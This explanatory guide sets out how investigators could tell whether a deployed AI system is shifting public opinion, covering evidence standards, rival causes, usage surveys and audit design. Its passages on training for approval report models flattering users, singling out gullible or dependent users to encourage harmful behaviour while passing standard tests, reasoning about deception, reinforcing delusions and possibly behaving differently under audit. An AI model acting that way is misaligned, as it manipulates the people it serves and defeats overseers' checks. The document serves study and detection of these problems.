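# How to detect whether a deployed AI system itself is shifting public opinion

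## What has to be shown before an opinion shift is blamed on a model

Developers train a large language model (LLM) on large amounts of text so that it can produce text. LLMs power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, the summaries above many search results, and the tools that polish users' posts on social networks. An operator is the person or company that deploys a model and configures it for some use, usually through a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that users seldom see. Many people now get political information through these systems, and researchers have begun to ask whether a model in public use can steer opinion. Steering means a consistent push, intended or not, on many people's beliefs in one direction.

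Suppose that national support for road pricing rises from 46% to 50% in a year, and that throughout the year a widely used assistant gives favourable answers to anyone who asks about the policy. This coincidence is weak evidence that the assistant caused the rise. The rise itself may be sampling error. A poll of 1,000 people commonly has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of about 4.8, so they could show a four-point rise when opinion had not changed. If larger or repeated polls confirm the change, an investigator who suspects the model still has to establish four claims.

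### The four claims

1. The outputs lean. A lean is the average direction and size of the tilt in a system's outputs on a topic, measured against a stated baseline. Investigators look for it with an audit, a planned test of the system's behaviour.
2. Enough people meet those outputs. The evidence here is usage records and surveys.
3. Exposure changed beliefs beyond the counterfactual, meaning what people would have believed had the system been absent or different. Showing this takes an experiment, or a natural experiment: an outside event, such as an outage, that changes exposure for some people and not others for reasons unrelated to their opinions.
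4. The lean comes from the model, as opposed to the people who instruct it, supply it with material or use it. Assigning a cause or a responsible party in this way is attribution.

Each claim needs its own evidence. The assistant may praise road pricing to too few people to affect public opinion. Millions may read the praise without changing their views. Or the answers may have changed minds, but the praise came from a sentence the operator wrote.

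None of the four claims concerns harm. If the assistant correctly reports that traffic fell in cities with a charge, and readers who had doubted it change their minds, it has steered them, but most people would call that learning. The same answer counts as leaning if the baseline is equal space for both sides, but not if the baseline is the evidence. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots were accurate about 92 to 95% of the time on most questions about when, where and how to vote, and in which six chatbots showed promise in rejecting election conspiracy theories. A chatbot that talks many users out of a false belief about ballots is pushing them all in the same direction. Evidence that a model moved opinion therefore doesn't establish that the movement was bad, which needs a separate argument.

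### Four routes of influence

The most familiar way a model could shift opinion is through conversation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over City Council member Nithya Raman in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Such explicit advice may be rare. In the Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary audit by Princeton researchers, AI judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant they did find seemed to lie in what the answers emphasised.

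A model can also edit or explain what people write to one another. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine LLMs from five families to improve human-written posts on contested topics, and explicitly told them to preserve the original voice and meaning. They scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after, and kept only rewrites that stayed on the author's side, since few users would publish a post that contradicted them. The rewrites still shifted the positions expressed, mostly in the same direction across families, for instance towards feminism and gun control and against atheism. A model's direct statements on a topic predicted its editing only moderately (a correlation of 0.41), and on atheism the two leaned in opposite directions. An audit of the assistant's answers about road pricing would therefore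 be weak evidence of how the same model edits posts on the subject.

When people use AI to edit their posts, the edits can also influence readers who never open a chatbot, an effect called spillover. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe this with a simple model of a social network. A post at position *x* reaches its readers as *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*, where *ν* is the position that the AI treats as neutral and *m*, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the original post. Each reader then averages their own starting view, with weight *λ*, and the posts they see, with weight 1 − *λ*, and the cycle repeats. If everyone starts at 0.50, *ν* is 0.70 and *m* is 0.9, the first edit moves a post by only 0.02. With *λ* at 0.1, opinion settles near 0.59, a shift almost five times the size of that edit. With *λ* at 0.5, it settles near 0.52, a shift no larger than the edit. Tsirtsis and colleagues are right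 that small biases can grow as they spread, but whether they do depends on how stubborn people are about the topic.

A system that ranks posts, videos or search results can favour one side by choosing what people see first, even if every item is accurate and made by a person. Reading the items one at a time won't reveal this bias, because it is in the selection.

The last route is posting as an agent, which is a model that someone has set up to take actions, such as publishing on a social network, over many steps without anyone approving each one. Readers may mistake the agent for a person, and one operator can run many accounts at once, making a view that few people hold look common.

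### How many people use chatbots for politics

Estimates of the share of US adults who have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on how pollsters ask, according to the Center for Information Technology Policy. The lower figure comes from Van Green (2026), *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, a Pew Research Center survey from October 2026. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 40% of those users, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate.

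A broader question produces a much higher estimate of chatbot use. For *Views on AI in elections* (2026), Verasight asked 1,000 adults in March what best described their reason for using chatbots to learn about politics. Some 56% said they never do, which leaves 44% who do. The question covered all kinds of politics, set no time period, and was worded as if respondents used chatbots, with "never" as one possible answer. The estimate also depends on how often people must use chatbots to be counted. In Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information* (September 2025), 47% used LLMs for politics at least occasionally, but only about 24% did so at least weekly. At the other extreme, when Pew asked where people turn first for breaking news, 1% named chatbots, according to Mediaite's *Overhyped?*.

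Many people also see AI text without seeking it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found that 13% of adults get news from chatbots, while 60% read the AI summaries above search results. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll of registered voters in which only 15% were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, but 62% were likely to use Google Search, where an AI summary may appear without their asking for it.

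If only exposed people changed their minds, a four-point national rise requires a net change among them of four points divided by their share of the population. How large an effect the road-pricing hypothesis requires therefore depends on the figure used for that share.

| What people reported | Share | Source | Net change needed among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning first to a chatbot for breaking news | 1% | Mediaite | Impossible (over 100 points) |
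| Using chatbots for 2026 election information | 8% | Van Green | 50 points |
| Getting news from chatbots | 13% | Gottfried and colleagues | 31 points |
| Using chatbots to inform themselves about politics | 44% | Verasight | 9 points |
| Reading AI summaries in search results | 60% | Gottfried and colleagues | 7 points |

Even the last row makes the hypothesis look too plausible, because few of the people who read search summaries will have read one about road pricing. Spillover has the opposite effect because it lowers the change needed among direct users. Usage logs avoid the wording problem, but the people in them are not a representative sample. Bode and Groome report an analysis of conversations with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and of ChatGPT conversations donated by users. Between 5 and 18% of the queries were political, and requests for facts far outnumbered requests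 for judgments.

### Rival explanations and what they predict

Six other explanations could account for all or part of the road-pricing case. Two of them deny that the assistant's answers did the work.

The default assumption is that an opinion shift has ordinary causes. Support for road pricing, for example, might rise because petrol prices moved, a party leader endorsed the policy, or a trial scheme succeeded. If such events fully explain the rise, support should have risen as much among people who never use the assistant as among similar people who do, and also in places where the assistant is unavailable. The opinion shift can also change the model, since a developer who retrains it on recent text may get more favourable answers about road pricing because the public had already become more favourable.

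An organised human campaign should produce a rise in support that tracks its spending and posting in time and place. Some campaigns use coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts work together while misleading others about who they are or who runs them. Campaigners may well write their posts with an LLM. There will then be a lot of machine-written text, but people will have chosen which side it supports, and if their opponents use the same model, its text will support both sides.

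In the remaining four explanations, the answers do lean, but the cause lies outside the model's own tendencies. If operator instructions are responsible, the lean should appear in one product and fade when the same model runs without that system prompt. Tsirtsis and colleagues documented an example when they recreated a feature on X in which Grok explains posts. They found that its explanations supported pro-life posts on abortion more often than pro-choice ones. According to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, the researchers removed X's instructions one at a time and traced the imbalance to one line telling Grok to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". The line does not mention abortion, so searching the system prompt for the topic would have missed it.

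If the developer deliberately trained a model to lean one way, the lean should persist across operators and remain when every system prompt is removed. It should also begin with a particular model version and be weaker or absent in competitors' models. When several companies' models lean the same way, as in the editing experiment, one company's private decision is a poor explanation. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest overlapping training data instead, though similar training methods could have the same result.

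A tilt in a chatbot's answers may come from its users. Someone who asks for the best arguments for road pricing will get them, and a chatbot that remembers past conversations may adapt its answers without being asked. Just before the 2026 midterms, the Center for Information Technology Policy tested the effect of memory by sending the same questions through the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users in five states, with memory on and with memory off. Memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the answers are spread. The effect is small, but its direction matters more here than its size, because this kind of personalisation pushes Democrats and Republicans apart and raises overall support for a policy only if the users already lean that way. If personalisation is the cause, the tilt should also shrink in a new account with no history.

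Outsiders can plant material that a model repeats, for example by publishing many web pages that it will find when it searches. If this has happened, the model's answers should repeat claims, wording or links from a few traceable sites. The slant should disappear when search is turned off, unless the material had already entered the training data. There is little evidence on how often this happens. *Voters are using AI to fact-check* (2026) reports that 90% of answers about the midterms from leading chatbots had a material flaw. But that figure combines factual errors, partisan lean and citations to foreign state-controlled outlets, and a citation does not show that anyone planted the source for a model to find.

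More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A successful trial scheme might account for three of the four points and the assistant for one, so the investigator has to identify the causes and estimate how much each contributed.

### Three senses of "the model itself"

If the rivals fail and the lean does belong to the model, the phrase "the model itself" still covers very different situations.

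Blaming a shift on the model may mean blaming an accidental tendency from training. For example, the training text, or the people who rated the model's answers, might have favoured road pricing, and the model reproduces that lean. Nothing in the system depends on whether a reader is persuaded, so the lean should be much the same whoever is asking.

A model's lean may be a by-product of optimising for some target. Suppose the developer trains the model to win high ratings from users, and users happen to give higher ratings to answers that favour road pricing. The developer isn't trying to persuade anyone, but the lean should strengthen as optimisation continues, and it should change when the audience's tastes or the target change.

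It may also mean that the system is pursuing a goal, choosing its outputs because they will move opinion. The sign of this is that the system adjusts to results. It changes its approach when one argument fails, concentrates on people who are open to persuasion, and perhaps behaves differently under audit. A measured lean is not evidence of such a goal, because a lean would also be expected under the other two senses. An observer also cannot tell from a post alone whether an agent acted on its own or at someone's direction.

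A lean that a developer trains in on purpose doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. In tests it looks like a tendency of the model, because it is stored in the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and persists whatever the operator writes in the system prompt. But someone chose it, just as X chose its instruction to Grok. Outside tests may be unable to distinguish it from an accidental lean, because the evidence of what the developer's staff decided is in the company's own records. An investigator who finds such a lean can therefore attribute it to the model without knowing who, if anyone, is responsible for it.

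## How a model could push opinion without being told to

A model can come to favor certain opinions without anyone intending it. This may result from ordinary training, or from optimizing for a target, such as clicks or approval, that is easier to meet once users' views have changed. These two processes should leave different traces in the model's outputs and in its users' beliefs.

### Leans that rival models share

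Companies train their chatbots in similar stages. They first train a base model to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it public web pages that competitors also use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's next steps. OpenAI trains the base model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then has the model answer many prompts, scores each answer on several reward signals, such as whether it is correct and whether users like it, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

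A model could come to favour one side on road pricing at any stage of its training. The web text it learns from may include more articles by economists who favour charges than by drivers who oppose them. The people who rate its answers may slightly prefer those that favour charges, and because training repeatedly adjusts the model towards the preferred answers, that preference can become a consistent tendency. A developer who uses another company's model to write example answers for training may also copy that model's lean.

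Leans affect public opinion more when assistants share them. Suppose five equally popular assistants each lean 2 points for or against road pricing, independently of one another. Their leans partly cancel, and the average across all five is typically about 0.9 points (2 divided by the square root of 5). If all five lean the same way, the average is the full 2 points, and a user who compares two of them will find that they agree.

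A lean of this kind should be much the same for every user and should also appear in competitors' models, as it did in the editing experiment by Tsirtsis and colleagues. Where a developer has published the base model, an investigator can compare it with the finished chatbot. If the base model already has the lean, it probably came from the training text, whereas a lean that appears only later probably came from the ratings or the example answers. But different companies' models would probably also agree if the evidence favours one side and all of them have learned it.

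### When changing the user pays

The idea that a system might gain by changing people developed in research on recommenders, the systems that choose which posts or articles to show. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) pointed out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score either by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict.

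In a simple example, the incentive matters only if the system looks more than one step ahead. Suppose a moderate user averages 0.3 clicks per step and an extreme user averages 0.5. The feed can turn the moderate user into an extreme one by showing, for a single step, material that gets only 0.2 clicks. Over ten steps, leaving the user alone gets 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 clicks, while pushing gets 0.2 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.7. A system that looks one step ahead never pushes, because it compares only 0.2 with 0.3. Looking two steps ahead is enough to reverse the choice, since pushing then gets 0.7 clicks and leaving the user alone gets 0.6.

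Krueger and colleagues found that keeping a system short-sighted can fail as a safeguard. They built a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more on the current step, while cooperating adds a whole point to the next one. Simple learners that optimised only the current step defected, as intended. They then trained many such learners side by side and, at intervals, replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. In large groups, cooperation often became dominant, even though every learner was still optimising a single step. Learners that happened to cooperate had collected the later rewards by the time the scores were compared, so they were more likely to be copied.

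A company does something similar if it runs twenty versions of a one-step feed for a month and keeps the version with the most clicks. If one version happens to push its users, it scores 4.7 where the others score 3.0, and the company keeps it without knowing why it scored higher. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that the later benefit of one learner's actions went to the next learner. This worked in the game but not in their simulated news feed. Selecting among versions of that feed made users' interests drift faster and further, although the simulation assumed that seeing a topic increases interest in it.

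*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short-sighted and long-sighted feeds using simulated users. These users chose more predictably when they held certain preferences, so a feed could gain engagement by moving them towards those preferences. The long-sighted feed earned 7.49 units of engagement, against 5.71 for the short-sighted one. But when the same choices were valued by users' original preferences, the long-sighted feed scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99, so the material that engaged users of the long-sighted feed was worth nothing to them by their original tastes. The short-sighted feed also shifted preferences, though less. Penalising the long-sighted feed for such shifts raised its score by the original preferences to 6.21 and lowered its engagement to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues designed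 the simulation so that a long-sighted system would act on the incentive to shift preferences, and they note that this may not hold in real settings.

If a real feed works this way, its users should drift towards whichever tastes are easiest to serve, and further than similar users who see a random or chronological feed. The drift should grow when the company trains for longer-term engagement. Clicks may also dip early on, the equivalent of the 0.2 step, before they rise. None of this might be visible in national averages. If people at both extremes click more than moderates do, the feed will push some moderates each way, and average support for road pricing may stay at 46% while fewer people hold moderate views. Investigators need an experiment on the real feed to find out whether any of this is happening on a particular platform, because simulations can't establish that.

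### Training on approval

Developers can also train chatbots for user approval, for instance by rewarding answers that get a thumbs-up. The best-known result is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

In an early experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). On political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied, however extreme. In conversations that resembled therapy, the researchers set up only 2% of users to reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, and gave them profiles that suggested gullibility or dependence. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for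 sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's. Mixing safety examples into the training improved test scores but did little to reduce the model's harmful behaviour.

If 2% of users are vulnerable, an auditor who tries 30 user profiles drawn at random has a 55% chance of including no vulnerable ones, and needs 149 profiles for a 95% chance of including at least one. Even then, the vulnerable profile has to contain the cues the model responds to. It is better to write vulnerable profiles deliberately and compare the model's answers to them with its answers to other users.

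A milder version of the problem seen in an 8-billion-parameter model with simulated users reached a commercial product in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April, and began to withdraw it on the 28th. According to OpenAI, the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also made changes to memory and used fresher data. It believes these changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update.

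In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that users later regret. But by the logic of the ten-step example, the longer horizon also increases the reward for making users easier to satisfy. OpenAI reported no measurements of what users came to believe in either of its two accounts, so the episode is good evidence about how approval can change a model but weak evidence about its effect on users' opinions.

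*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates how flattery might change beliefs. The simulated user starts undecided. In each of 100 rounds, the user states a view, the chatbot replies with a fact, and the user updates their belief by the rules of probability. Each fact is 1.5 times as likely if one answer is true as if the other is. A user who assumes the chatbot is impartial multiplies the odds of the answer the fact supports by 1.5 each time, and needs only twelve more facts on one side than on the other to go from 50% to over 99% confidence. An impartial chatbot rarely misleads such a user. A flattering one picks or invents a fact that supports whatever the user has just said, so an early, random leaning grows stronger. When the chatbot flattered every time, half the simulated users became nearly certain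 of the false answer and half of the true one. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but did not remove it, because it could still choose which facts to mention.

The chatbot in this simulation has no preferred answer, and its users end up on both sides. So if a model is trained on individual approval, its users' beliefs should split, with each user moving in the direction of their first statements. The model's answers about road pricing should also reverse when the user's stated view does. If a particular update causes both effects, they should begin on its release date and fade after it is withdrawn.

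Seeking a whole audience's approval creates a different pressure, because a single message has to please the majority. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each campaign statement, a model received a real candidate's biography and wrote two versions. Another LLM played twenty voters with different personal histories, who each commented on the versions and chose one. The researchers then trained the model to write the version that most voters chose and, in a variant called text feedback, to predict the voters' comments as well.

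After training with text feedback, Qwen's statements won 53.0% of contests against those of its untrained version, and Llama's won 54.9%. An LLM judge then checked all the messages for problems.

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
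| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Most of these changes are small in absolute terms, and the last row shows Llama improving. The abstract makes the election result look tidier than it is by pairing Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation and 12.5% increase in populism. Only the sales task was tested on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

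Still, two companies' models moved the same way on four of the five measures when they faced the same audience. Similar targets can therefore produce a shared lean, and an investigator who finds one shouldn't assume that overlapping training text caused it. The models here drifted towards a style, since they wrote for whichever candidate they were given. A system that has adapted to an audience this way can be expected to use that style for candidates from every party, and to use it more as training continues.

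### Pursuing a goal

None of the systems described so far needs to aim at a particular opinion. A goal-directed system would, and answers about AI seem an obvious place to look for one. An assistant that praises its maker or argues that AI systems deserve rights is not necessarily acting in its own interest, though it may seem to be.

There are simpler explanations. The developer's own publicity may be in the training text, its staff may have written the example answers, and fiction is full of machines that ask for freedom. The bias also extends to matters where a political aim is implausible. El and Zou cite *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). A model that grades text might favour its own simply because it has learned to prefer the style it writes in.

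An investigator can narrow down the possible causes by asking models from several AI companies to rank those companies. If every model ranks the same company first, the likely cause is either text that all the models were trained on or that company's merits. If each model ranks its own maker first, something in each company's training is responsible, but it may only be the example answers used in that training. Even a large, consistent bias of this sort doesn't establish that a model has a goal, because the model might not do anything differently if its answers failed to persuade.

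Targeting persuadable people is a better sign, but the experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that it isn't conclusive either. Their model singled out vulnerable users because training had rewarded it for doing so, and it had learned to get approval. Its written reasoning was also inconclusive. When the researchers let the model reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and quite often expressed a willingness to deceive. The researchers acknowledge that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

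A system with a goal would pursue the same end by different means. If its goal were to raise support for road pricing, it should push supporters and opponents towards the same position, using different arguments for each. It should also keep doing this when it reduces its approval or clicks, whereas a system that had only learned to please would stop. Outsiders can test some of this in conversation with the system, but the stronger tests for hidden goals need access that only the developer has.

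### The "spiral" reports

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes the nearest thing to a public case of goal-directed steering. The essay, based on a manual search through hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit, describes people who believed they had "awakened" a conscious personality in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. Many began to post long texts, largely written by the chatbot, about spirals, recursion and machine consciousness. Some campaigned for AI rights. Others published "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar personalities in other people's chatbots.

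Several of Lopez's observations suggest that the model was the source. People with very different interests arrived at the same themes, and some were upset to learn that others had reached insights they had thought were theirs alone. Lopez saw almost no such activity before January 2025, then a surge at the start of April. Activity cooled in August after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, although the company restored it within days. The late-April update that OpenAI withdrew came too late to have started the surge, and Lopez suspects an earlier update, released on 27 March.

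Another possible explanation is that users introduced these ideas and the model went along with them. Interest in mysticism, heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, and mental illness were among the strongest predictors Lopez found. In the few transcripts available, users had often started with somebody else's seed, which would explain why the themes matched. Some personalities rejected the spiral ideas, apparently because their users did. Lopez also cites an estimate that GPT-4o handled 65% of ChatGPT queries, so it would have featured in most ChatGPT cases even if every model behaved alike. And a search for accounts that fit a pattern cannot show how many people used the same model without developing that pattern.

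Chat logs offer a more direct test of whether the chatbot or the user led the other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed some 390,000 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Lopez regards such delusions as related to the spiral cases but distinct from them, though both involved belief in the chatbot's sentience. The study used an LLM to mark each message that endorsed a delusion, and found that the chatbot's earlier messages helped to predict the user's later ones, beyond what the user's own history predicted. At first, the user's influence on the chatbot was about four and a half times as strong as the chatbot's on the user, but it faded faster, and after about two turns the chatbot's influence was greater. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones.

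These results suggest that the chatbot is not purely passive, but they rely on the order of events. A user's worsening illness, for example, could change the conversation in ways that show up first in the chatbot's replies. Most of the participants also came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages, and that the chatbot claimed feelings or sentience in all but one of the 19 logs. These findings also fit the account of mutual reinforcement, but they are not independent confirmation because they appear to come from the same logs.

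The evidence for a goal is much weaker than the evidence for influence. Lopez thinks the personalities most likely spread without a plan. One reader suggested in a comment on the essay that sympathetic users will copy and pass on the personalities that claim to be conscious and to deserve rights, whether or not the claims are true. Users would then be selecting among personalities, much as the company with twenty feeds does, and the personalities that survived would look self-interested. To find out how much GPT-4o itself contributed, someone would have to run the same long, neutral conversations through its versions from before and after 27 March, and through other companies' models, and count how often the spiral themes appear unprompted.

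## Testing whether a system's answers lean one way

To test whether an assistant leans one way on road pricing, an investigator collects many of its answers, scores how strongly each one favours the policy, and compares the average score with a baseline.

1. Choose the topics and the baseline before collecting any answers, so that nobody can pick the ones that happen to give a striking result. Include control topics on which there is no side to take, such as the opening hours of polling stations.
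2. Write questions as users would, in several phrasings. If some of them assume that road pricing is a good idea, the same number should assume that it is a bad one.
3. Ask each question many times, in a new conversation each time, because chatbots rarely give the same answer twice.
4. Have people or other models score the answers blind, which means without knowing which system or setting produced them.
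5. Estimate the average lean with a statistical model that allows for the similarity between answers to the same question.

Detecting a small lean takes many answers. With a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no lean, an investigator needs roughly (2.8 ÷ *d*)² independent answers for an 80% chance of detecting a lean of *d* standard deviations (SD). That is about 31 answers for a lean of 0.5 SD and 784 for a lean of 0.1 SD. An audit with 50 answers per topic will usually detect a lean of 0.4 SD and usually miss one of 0.1 SD.

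### One set of answers, four baselines

Suppose judges place each answer on a scale from 0 (entirely against road pricing) to 100 (entirely for it), and the assistant's answers average 60. Whether they lean, and which way, depends on what they are compared with. The positions in this table are invented too.

| Baseline | Position on the scale | Lean of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of both sides | 50 | 10 points for |
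| Consensus of transport economists | 80 | 20 points against |
| Median voter | 45 | 15 points for |
| The same assistant a year earlier | 60 | None |

Equal treatment is the easiest standard to apply, and companies promise something close to it. Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*. The standard works badly when the evidence is one-sided, because an assistant could meet it by giving a false claim about ballots as much space as the correction. Measuring answers against expert consensus avoids that problem, but it only works on questions experts can settle. Economists can estimate how much a congestion charge reduces traffic, but whether it is fair to low-income drivers is partly a matter of values.

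If lean is measured against the median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other, the baseline differs between countries and changes over time. If the assistant is moving opinion, this baseline will move with it, and the measured lean will shrink as the effect grows. Using an earlier version of the assistant as the baseline avoids this problem, but can only show whether the assistant's lean has changed.

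*Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model's apparent lean can depend on the group it is compared with. The researchers had 31 models vote on bills from Congress and answer 46 survey questions about policy, then placed them on the same scales as real legislators and voters. The models fell between the two parties on the main partisan scale for legislators, but looked clearly Democratic when compared with voters. Even the most conservative models were only slightly to the right of the average "weak Democrat" voter. The comparison group may not explain the whole difference, because the questions also differed and the researchers told the models to pretend to be a legislator in one case and a voter in the other.

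Aldahoul and colleagues also found that a moderate average can hide strong leans. A model could be to the left of committed Democrats on some issues and to the right of committed Republicans on others. An investigator should therefore report results for each topic as well as any average.

The most relevant baseline for judging whether an assistant is moving opinion is what its users would otherwise have read, but this is hard to measure. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) sent their questions to Google Search as well as to 12 models, but the search results were so different in form that they could not always compare them directly with the models' answers.

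### Questionnaires and forced choices

Many audits give models political questionnaires written for people, because the answers are easy to count. But few users ask a chatbot to tick "agree" or "disagree". The essay *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* criticises a study whose prompt was so restrictive that the model never declined to give an opinion. The researchers also put dozens of questions into one prompt, so earlier answers could affect later ones.

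Forcing a model to choose can produce lopsided results. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test in which Convovo, a research and design studio, told Grok and OpenAI's GPT to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races, without hedging. Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT named the Democrat in 97%. Picking likely winners would not explain these results, because GPT named the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok named the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

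These percentages measure how consistent a preference is, not how strong it is. A model that rates one party's candidates at 51 and the other's at 49, and always names the higher, will name the same party every time, but the slant in its ordinary answers could still be too small for a reader to notice. Part of the split may also have come from the web pages the models found. For example, Grok's searches returned a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers.

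Changing the task can even reverse which way a system appears to lean. Digital Trends reports that when The Washington Post tested several chatbots on political questions, Grok gave more right-leaning responses than the others but still presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. Someone who knew only the forced-choice result would have expected more right-leaning arguments than left-leaning ones, though the two tests may have used different versions of Grok.

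Indirect questions can also give misleading results. Many models refused to predict the winner of the 2024 election, so Cen and colleagues asked them how Harris voters, Trump voters and voters as a whole would each answer exit-poll questions. They used the replies to calculate which candidate's supporters each model treated as more typical of all voters. The implied winner changed from one exit-poll question to the next, so no single result should be treated as the model's hidden belief.

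### Consumer products and programming access

OpenAI objected that Convovo had run the forced-choice test through a developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Most audits are open to the same objection because researchers usually reach models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send thousands of questions cheaply. The consumer product adds the company's system prompt, search tools, safety filters and a memory of earlier conversations.

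Testing a system through its API can overstate or understate the problems users see on its website. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 both ways, though they studied delusion and flattery, not politics. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with a model playing a troubled or conspiratorial user. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, through the API as on the website, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller gap in the opposite direction, with more bad behaviour on the website.

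The consumer interface and the API can also draw on different sources. An audit of shopping advice, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), found that ChatGPT relied mainly on editorial and review sites in the consumer interface but shifted towards manufacturers and brands through the API. In politics, a similar shift from newspapers to campaign websites could change which way the answers lean. The causes of such gaps are hard to identify. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot confirm that a company runs the same model version in both places, even when the names match.

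Testing the product itself is slower than testing through the API, and sometimes impractical. Cen and colleagues needed to ask over 12,000 questions almost every day, but in 2024 most chatbots strictly limited the number of messages. They would also have needed new accounts every day to stop earlier questions from influencing later answers. A reasonable compromise is to run the full set of questions through the API and a random sample through the product, and to report how much the answers differ.

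### Errors in scoring

Even careful human judges often disagree about an answer. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, two research assistants scored every reply, and their scores for particular behaviours correlated at only 0.41. Each assistant agreed more closely with an AI judge than with the other assistant. AI judges also cost much less, but one that agrees with people can still be inaccurate, because it may share their biases or those of the model it is scoring.

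Random errors in classifying answers make a lean look smaller than it is. Suppose 60% of answers favour road pricing, 40% oppose it, and a judge classifies 85% of each kind correctly. The judge will count 0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × 40 = 57% as favourable, so a 20-point gap will look like a 14-point gap.

A slanted judge is worse, because it can create a lean where there is none. If it scores every answer 0.2 points too favourably towards road pricing, a neutral assistant will appear to support the policy. Subtracting one set of scores from another, such as those from before and after an update, cancels the error if the judge is equally wrong about both sets. Differences are therefore more trustworthy than absolute scores. Investigators can also test the judge on pairs of texts that make matching arguments for and against a policy, and can use judges from several companies. However, the judges may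 all make the same mistake if the companies' models share a lean.

### Measuring the lean of an editor

Tsirtsis and colleagues use this kind of subtraction in their editing experiment, with each human post as its own baseline. If the original post scores *x* and the edited version scores *y*, the lean of that edit is *β* = *y* − *x*.

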